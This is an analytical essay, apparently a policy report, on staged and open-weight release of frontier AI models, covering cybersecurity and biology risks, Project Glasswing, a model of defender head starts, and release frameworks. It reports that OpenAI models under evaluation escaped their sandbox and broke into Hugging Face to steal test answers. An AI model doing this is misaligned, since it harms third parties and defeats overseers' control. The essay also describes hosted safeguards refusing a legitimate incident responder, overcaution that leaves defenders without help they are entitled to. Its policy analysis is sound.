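Researchers can test what a closed model does without having its weights, but they need the developer's cooperation for the most sensitive tests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes ExploitGym, a test by researchers at four universities and institutes. It contains 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to turn a real vulnerability into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 120. The public needs to know about these abilities,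 and outsiders measured them on closed models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given feedback and helped run the test, and any of them could have refused, whereas researchers don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model.

Amodei is right that publishing weights does not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that it makes existing ones easier to remove. But it also lets more people study the problem, as the signatories argue. A developer could provide much of this benefit by publishing a model some way behind the frontier, unless the behaviour that researchers need to study appears only in the strongest models.

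### Finding and repairing software flaws

The signatories argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. This is plausible in software because a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it permanently, after which an attacker who finds the same flaw gains nothing.

A simplified example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws. Existing tools have a 10% chance of finding each flaw, and a new model has a 50% chance. Defenders search first and fix every flaw they find. Attackers then search independently for the flaws that remain.

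| Who has the new model | Flaws that defenders repair | Flaws that attackers then find |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 9 of the remaining 90 |
| Vetted defenders only | 50 | 5 of the remaining 50 |
| Everyone | 50 | 25 of the remaining 50 |
| Attackers only | 10 | 45 of the remaining 90 |

Giving defenders the model reduces attackers' successes from 45 to 25 if attackers already have it, as the signatories would expect. If attackers do not have it, publishing the weights raises their successes from 9 to 25, even though defenders get the model at the same time and search first. Giving the model only to vetted defenders results in the fewest successes, 5.

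The effect of publishing weights can reverse as models improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and everyone has a model that finds 90% of them. Defenders would repair 90, and attackers would find 9 of the remaining 10, no more than they found with the old tools. It is therefore consistent to expect AI to make software safer in the long run and to fear that it will make software less safe over the next few years.

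Real software differs from the example in some ways that help defenders and others that help attackers. Two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. Many organisations install repairs late or never, which helps attackers. Vetting also denies some defenders access to the model. Once attackers obtain it, perhaps by buying access from an illegal reseller, those defenders are in the position shown in the table's last row.

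Companies' experience in 2026 suggests that many defenders want stronger models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the government in June to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, arguing that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) saw an inconsistency, since Anthropic had made the letter's case when the government pulled Fable 5. But Fable 5 was a hosted model with safeguards. A person can consistently want many defenders to have such a model and doubt that a downloadable model with the same ability would help defenders more than attackers.

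There is less evidence that open models do better at this work than closed ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused. It noted, however, that nobody could compare the costs properly without knowing exactly what the work involved.

### The Hugging Face incident

In a better-documented case, an AI agent broke into the internal systems of the model-download site Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a company machine, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers.

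Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed inside the company.

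OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their refusals reduced and without the filters it uses in public products. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolated them from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

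The main facts are well established, since the victim and the company responsible agree on them. The evidence for the refusals comes mostly from Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed only that Hugging Face was already using open models for its investigation when the two companies made contact. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it. The account is believable because others had similar trouble. For example, Fable 5 refused even to proofread Willison's article about the attack.

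Some headlines, such as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), overstated GLM-5.2's role. Hugging Face says its own monitoring system detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped work out what the intruder had done.

The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether open models help more defenders than attackers. Hugging Face is also unusually well placed to run a large model, with engineers and hardware that a small hospital would not have.

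The incident gives some support to both sides of the argument. The signatories had warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and Hugging Face investigated for days without knowing whose model had attacked it. But the attack also showed what a very capable model can do with weakened safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model can weaken its safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In an interview with Forlini (2026) for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called open source the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers have.

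Closed developers can fix part of the problem by giving vetted defenders more access. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, and Anthropic offers verified users a tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, thinks companies should not treat such exceptions as a fallback. Writing for the security training company SANS, he advised them to test an open-weight model before they need one. A vetted account also does not let a company keep its logs on its own machines.

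The case is strong evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available. It is weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the task despite being well behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

### Why biology may favour attackers

The letter discusses attack and defence in cybersecurity but does not mention biological weapons. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers strongly, because defence would take much longer than attack. His example of a fast defence is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to hurry Covid-19 vaccines into use.

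Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, so designing and testing a vaccine need not take years. Making billions of doses and vaccinating people with them, which Amodei calls an "operational task", took much longer. AI can speed up vaccine design much more easily than it can speed up trials, factories and clinics. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but each person needs a separate injection and may refuse it.

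Defenders also have less chance to act before an attack in biology than in software. Programmers can find and remove flaws before anyone exploits them. Researchers can prepare for likely diseases, but they cannot vaccinate everyone against every virus that someone might build. The most promising biological defences therefore don't depend on identifying the virus in advance, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks, and checks by DNA suppliers on what customers order. Governments and companies can adopt all of these without publishing the weights of a frontier model.

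Defenders are also fewer and easier to identify in biology than in cybersecurity. Every organisation with a computer needs some protection against hackers, so any vetting scheme will leave many out. Vaccine developers, public health agencies and university laboratories are a much smaller group, and many already go through official checks to work with dangerous pathogens. A developer could give most of them trusted access, which weakens the case for giving everyone access.

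Amodei's asymmetry would matter much less if models gave attackers little practical help. Producing a dangerous virus takes laboratory skill, and no model has yet helped anyone cause a pandemic. But if a model does help attackers in practice, the argument that openness lets defenders keep up fails for biology, even if it holds for software. A developer considering whether to publish a model therefore cannot answer concerns about pathogens by pointing out that the model helps repair code.

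### Who profits from each position

Many signatories would earn money from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Forlini's article on the letter adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building chips of their own, so developers and users of open models could become more important customers. According to 吕, Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents out servers on which customers run open models. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could never afford to train a frontier model. Replit's service relies on other companies' models, so the company gains directly when those models get cheaper.

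Closed developers have the opposite interest. When the letter came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and most of their value depended on customers continuing to pay for hosted models. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, both had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Amodei says Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both accounts may be true, because Anthropic openly supports other measures against Chinese developers, including limits on chip sales. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power.

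Explanations based on a company's commercial interests are easy to invent and hard to test, and they explain little if they can account equally well for its signing the letter and its refusing to. On 25 July 吕 attributed OpenAI's absence from the letter to its need to protect its income from closed models, but OpenAI had already signed by then. Three days later Forlini suggested a commercial reason for OpenAI's support, that it may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. ITHome passed on a similar explanation for Amazon's absence, that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon signed within days.

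A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, because people tend to notice evidence that favours their income, and companies can choose which facts to publish. Nvidia's assertion that open models make everyone safer should therefore count for little on its own, as should Anthropic's assertion that open models may favour attackers. But neither claim is false just because someone profits from it. Whether a defender can repair software faster than an attacker can exploit it depends on the software and the people involved.

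Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Hugging Face, which depends on open models, declined to use its own emergency as an argument against safeguards. The letter's signatories admitted that nobody can take back a release. Amodei rejected a ban that he acknowledged would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic gave up less than it might seem, however, because the chip controls and the action against distillation that he proposed instead would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

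## What staged release means and what a delay achieves

A developer can also release a frontier model in stages and use the time between them to learn and prepare. In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing a small version of a model for anyone to use, then larger versions later. It now usually means giving a few chosen users access to the full model before admitting more.

### GPT-2 and smaller versions first

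On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company feared that people would use it to write spam and fake news, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

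OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). It spent the interval studying the model with outside partners and reported the results in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of articles the model wrote. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use without other methods. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

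The credibility scores supported publishing the full model, because they suggested that its text would be only slightly more credible than the previous version's. But the Cornell researchers needed only samples of text, which OpenAI could have given them without publishing any weights. Only the search for actual misuse required a public release, and a lack of misuse of the weaker versions was limited evidence about the full model.

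The delay also lost much of its effect ten weeks before it ended. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight copy of OpenAI's model, trained with about $50,000 of computing.

### Six levels of access, and structured access

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, set out six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The table adds an example of each.

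| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | A model that a laboratory uses only internally |
| Gradual or staged | Use what the developer has opened so far | GPT-2 during 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's app or website | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Build their own software on the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights | gpt-oss |
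| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the data and code | OLMo |

The staged level fits awkwardly among the others because it describes how access changes over time, while they describe access at a single moment. Every version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published was downloadable, whereas a developer can stage a hosted model without ever publishing its weights. The scale also measures what users can do with a model but not how many people can use it. An interface open to 50 companies and one open to everybody both count as API access, although staged release in its current sense is mainly about moving from the first to the second.

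Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, introduced the related idea of structured access in 2022. Commey describes it as the hosted end of the range, in which the developer mediates every use. The developer can therefore give different people different permissions and change them later. Structured access differs from staged release in that it concerns control at any one time rather than how access changes. Widening the group of users depends on structured access, because once a stage includes the weights, anyone with a copy can share it.

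### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot began selling hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. This sequence looks like staged release, but it worked as a precaution only if somebody used the interval to learn about the model or prepare for the release of its weights, and if discovering a problem could have postponed that release.

The evidence points more towards marketing and logistics. Hosted access was open to the public, so defenders got no head start over attackers. Moonshot was the only seller for eleven days, which let it earn money and attention before other hosts could compete. The seven companies that offered K3 on the day the weights came out had probably prepared for a known date. Moonshot also set a deadline for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, rather than making the release depend on what it learned before then.

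Even a short hosted period has some value, because a developer can find a serious fault while it still controls every copy. Publishing the weights changed little for small defenders, who still needed a hosting company. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models is the most important current case of widening access in stages. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase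 and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other participants. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

The early discoveries explain the caution. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic wanted to offer these abilities widely eventually, but it first needed safeguards to block dangerous uses. It planned to test the safeguards on a weaker Opus model, an approach that partly resembled the staged release of GPT-2.

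On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the robust safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either.

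One week later Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough. On 9 June it released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though they sometimes caught harmless requests. Participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

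Three days after the launch, a US government order took both forms offline. By 27 June the government had allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

In August Anthropic began letting more people benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. The company's business customers could use the model to scan their own code, and security companies could build it into their products. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a user of such a product might receive a suggested repair but could not ask the model to write an attack. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer share its useful results while keeping control of it.

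In October, Anthropic replaced its one-by-one selection of partners with an application system. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. According to a Korean forum summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for the second level, Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks. Glasswing members moved to the third level, Specialized Access. Each higher level blocks fewer requests but requires stricter checks on identity and security.

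Mythos 5.2 followed in November under the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a similar programme for the life sciences. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through a government version of Amazon's cloud.

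### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI took a similar step on 26 June 2026, but at the US government's request. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a few trusted partners and told the government who those partners were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, and found the administration's criteria unclear.

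OpenAI ran the preview partly to satisfy the government, but it also said it wanted to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still work without constant interruptions. Real customers can answer the second question better than testers can. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools" from users, developers and defenders who need them. It planned a general release within weeks.

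OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and below the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. If that was right, a short test of the safeguards was easier to justify than a long period of exclusive access for defenders, which OpenAI was not asking for.

### Whether defenders use the time

Anthropic wrote in August that Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became widely available. This argument for delay depends on three assumptions:

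- Defenders use the head start to make repairs, and the repairs reach the people who need them.
- Attackers cannot get a comparable model in the meantime.
- The stage ends before the costs of waiting exceed the gains.

Defenders found many flaws. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

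Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the same update gives the figures for serious flaws.

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers examined it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
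| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports without review because the maintainers preferred that. Other maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic noted that most of the usual 90-day wait before it publishes a flaw had not yet passed, and that it had probably missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

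By autumn the usual 90 days had passed for the early reports, but few repairs had been recorded. On 2 November Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A separate public ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed. The security company VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck also criticised Anthropic's new scanning service for leaving maintainers to check the results. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had refused to classify 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

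Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied that the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. It leaves out the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. This correction is important because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the whole ledger marked as fixed. But it doesn't answer the criticism as it applies to open-source software. Anthropic had said much the same in October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which named human checking as the bottleneck.

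The assumption that defenders will use the time is therefore sound for companies with paid security teams but weak for volunteers. A longer delay would help volunteers only if they also got people or tools to write and test fixes. Anthropic took a step in this direction in August with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but the credits pay for more use of Claude, not for maintainers' time.

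#### Defenders outside the circle

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations. It started with those whose software many others rely on, so that one repair protects people who never use the model. For most of the organisations it added in June, it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

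This reasoning works only if the software's users install the patch, and a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos wrote working attack code for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A hospital that updates its computers once a month may be in more danger just after a patch comes out than it was while nobody knew of the flaw. CyberScoop reported that three security organisations, including the Cloud Security Alliance and SANS, said organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. A narrow first stage can still reduce the total harm, but defenders outside it have to keep up with patches that come out much faster than before.

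#### Who chooses the partners

Selective access also lets a developer decide which security companies can sell the best service. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Its reporter observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers.

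The choice of launch partners was defensible, since securing an operating system, a browser or a large cloud service protects many people. It also favoured companies that were already large, some of which had invested in Anthropic or sold its models. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had rejected a better candidate. Amazon and Google would likely be on the list whether Anthropic chose partners for their reach or for their business ties to it, so the list alone is not proof of favouritism.

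An application system with published levels is fairer than private lobbying because a rejected company can compare itself with the stated requirements, but the developer still makes the decision. Anthropic suggested in April that such projects might eventually be best run by an independent body with members from companies and government. That body would have less reason to favour Anthropic's customers, but it could have favourites of its own, and government influence might lead it to exclude foreign defenders who protect the same software.

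### Whether attackers have to wait

A restricted stage gives defenders no advantage if attackers obtain the same abilities by theft or from another developer. Glasswing partners use the model on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers and never receive the weights, so a careless partner could not leak them. A thief who got a partner's password could use the model, but only until Anthropic closed the account.

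Each new user still gives attackers another possible way to gain access. By 15 December 2026, members at the Defense Access level must therefore adopt phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys, which work like passwords for programs. Anthropic also logs members' use by default to detect misuse.

Partners could leak their discoveries as well. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker who had no access to Mythos. For many early flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code that hides the details but lets the company prove later what it knew. Such lists remain dangerous for longer when maintainers are slow to make repairs.

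Choosing customers carefully also doesn't prevent harm from a model used inside the developer's own company. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation in August identified the main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face as IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

Competitors are harder to control than partners. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Open-weight models arrived near the early end of that range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at breaking into networks in AISI's tests, became available to download almost seven months after Glasswing began.

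So attackers who relied on open models probably had to wait several months, at least for this ability. Skilled attackers may have waited less, since they could try to get past Fable 5's safeguards from June or use closed models from other companies. Seven months gave Mozilla time to repair hundreds of flaws, but volunteers with thousands to work through needed longer. If open rivals soon catch up, defenders shouldn't expect a long delay, but they can still make good use of a short one.

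### A model of who has to wait

Commey turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. It compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the model stays hosted or restricted;
- a defender-first window, after which the developer publishes the weights;
- immediate open weights with default safeguards;
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

The policies affect three groups. If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, might steal weights, distill a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are many separate organisations, some of which also lack access when a model is restricted.

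The main variables are rates per year. Sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at rate λS, and defenders at rate λD. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so if λS is 4, adversaries wait three months on average. A third rate, μ, measures how fast the chosen defenders turn access into working protection. The window lasts τ years. Other variables represent the benefits of wider access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, and the lasting loss that may follow because nobody can recall published weights. The model sums benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones.

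Commey's main result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate (λS) than defenders do (λD). In Commey's example, the yearly rates are 0.95 and 0.70, so after one year an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights would raise both chances of access to 100%, which would add more to the defender's expected capability than to the adversary's. Withholding a model to stop a foreign intelligence service may therefore mostly delay defenders such as hospitals.

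That result does not mean that publication is better, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitute and so gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey's conclusion depends on how much harm these attackers would do, how much protection the additional defenders would provide, and how bad an irreversible mistake would be.

#### The chance that a head start works

For a defender-first window to help, the chosen defenders must have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. The probability of this is:

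μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race if time were unlimited. The second part lowers that chance because the window closes after τ years.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, so μ is 0.5. Adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute, so λS is 4. The window lasts one year. The fraction is 0.5 / 4.5, or about 0.111, and the second part is 1 − e^(−4.5), or about 0.989. Their product is 0.110, so the head start works about 11% of the time. Keeping the window open forever would raise the chance only to 11.1%, because the adversaries would still usually finish first.

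The table compares this example with three others that use the same formula. They assume that adversaries wait nine months on average, the middle of Anthropic's forecast for its competitors.

| Average time to deploy protection | Average time until adversaries have a substitute | Length of the window | Chance that the head start works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 6 months | 9 months | 6 months | 49% |
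| 6 months | 9 months | 1 year | 58% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 70% |

When defenders need six months, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 49% to 58%. Halving the time they need while keeping the six-month window raises it from 49% to 70%. This supports the critics who want Glasswing to concentrate on repairs. Finding another 12,000 flaws does little good if each one takes as long to fix as before, or longer.

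#### What the model can support

With Commey's example values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years followed by publication, which narrowly beats immediate open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because the values are illustrative and the length is close to the model's two-year maximum.

To see how much the values matter, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of them. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations with a wider range of values, and in 7.7% with a narrower range.

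Whether controlled access was best depended more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It was best in 25.3% of the combinations where sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. A developer can therefore have a good reason to restrict a model even when a strong state already has an equivalent, if many less capable criminals don't have one.

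Some of the simplifications matter for the Mythos case. The model leaves out leaks from chosen partners, which makes the window look safer than it is. It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, both groups could download it on the same day. Who benefited first depended on who could run it and put it to use. Commey separately tested the effect of delays in putting weights to use. With the example values, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders used the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

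### When a stage should end

Waiting has drawbacks even when it protects people. Researchers and businesses lose the use of a better model, and defenders without early access work with weaker tools. The developer does not bear all of these losses and may profit from some of them, since it can sell exclusive access. Commey points out that a laboratory may therefore restrict a model for longer than is good for society. A company that gains from wide adoption and doesn't bear the harm from misuse may equally well release a model too early.

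Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 for ordinary work 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, less than the 90 days that maintainers usually get to repair a flaw. Releasing it that soon was reasonable only if its safeguards kept attackers from using its hacking ability, so any further delay in attackers getting that ability now depended on the classifiers.

Anthropic has set no date for ending vetting in cybersecurity and advanced biology. Its programme has come to resemble Commey's controlled access more than a temporary restriction followed by release, although more people can apply and the price per million input tokens has fallen, from $25 for Mythos Preview once participants' credits ran out to $8 for Mythos 5.2. A permanent restriction is easier to justify for detailed help with dangerous viruses than for hacking ability that anyone can get by downloading a model.

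Each model needs a separate judgment about whether the restriction still protects anyone. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 at breaking into networks, there was less reason to keep that level of ability from ordinary defenders. Mythos 5.2 is stronger. It scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, so vetting may still gain some time before abilities that no open model has reached become widely available. The rules of a developer's release framework determine how it should measure this and what should trigger the next step.

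## Designing and comparing staged release frameworks

A release framework is a set of rules, written in advance, for deciding who may use a model and when. Most developers' frameworks are chains of conditional promises, as Zhang explains. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer will add stated safeguards or narrow access. A complete framework has to settle six questions, because a developer will otherwise settle them under pressure to launch:

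1. What triggers a restriction?
2. What evidence must the developer collect?
3. Who gets access at each stage?
4. What ends a stage?
5. What happens if the judgement was wrong?
6. Who decides?

### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published rules specifically for open-weight models near the frontier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts these models into three zones.

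| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have maliciously fine-tuned | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers and auditors, or offer hosted access while evaluating a release of the weights |
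| Red | The model crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

The red lines concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of human control. They come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of that framework's rules are written for developers who still control access to their models. The open-weight version keeps the same red lines but widens the safety margin, so a model with published weights crosses them at a lower measured ability than a hosted one.

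Assessors set this margin by weighing four factors. Three determine how much danger a release creates: the settings in which people will run the model, who might use it to cause harm, and what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. The fourth is how much harm society can absorb, for example because companies fix their software quickly or DNA suppliers check orders. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same weights could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. The framework has no formula for combining the four factors. Assessors must make an overall judgement, and two who agree on every test result could still choose different zones.

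Tse and colleagues want developers to gather evidence by attacking their own models before release, such as by fine-tuning them to do harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or by editing the weights directly. They also want auditors to get full access, and developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change the training data, the tools a model can use or their release plan.

Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests and industry self-regulation. This avoids burdening harmless models, but the standard shifts as closed models improve. A model "well below the frontier" in 2028 could be better at hacking than any model of 2026. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers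 to review periodically whether the threshold should change given the cumulative trend.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. For hosted models, the companion framework relies on identity checks, filters and oversight of how customers use the model, and a developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. So in practice, most yellow-zone measures apply before publication. They can allow time to test a model and prepare for it, but they do not make the published weights safer.

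Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's main example. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is closer to real staging than Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, because vetted partners saw the model before the public did. However, the framework does not state which zone GLM-5.3 belonged to, what the partners found, or what result would have stopped publication. Z.ai helped write the rules and supplied the example, so the case is weak evidence that the rules would restrain a reluctant developer.

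If assessors move a model to the red zone after its release, nobody can suspend it. Tse and colleagues would then rely on hosting companies and download sites, which can check customers' identities and monitor use, and on techniques for tracing modified copies.
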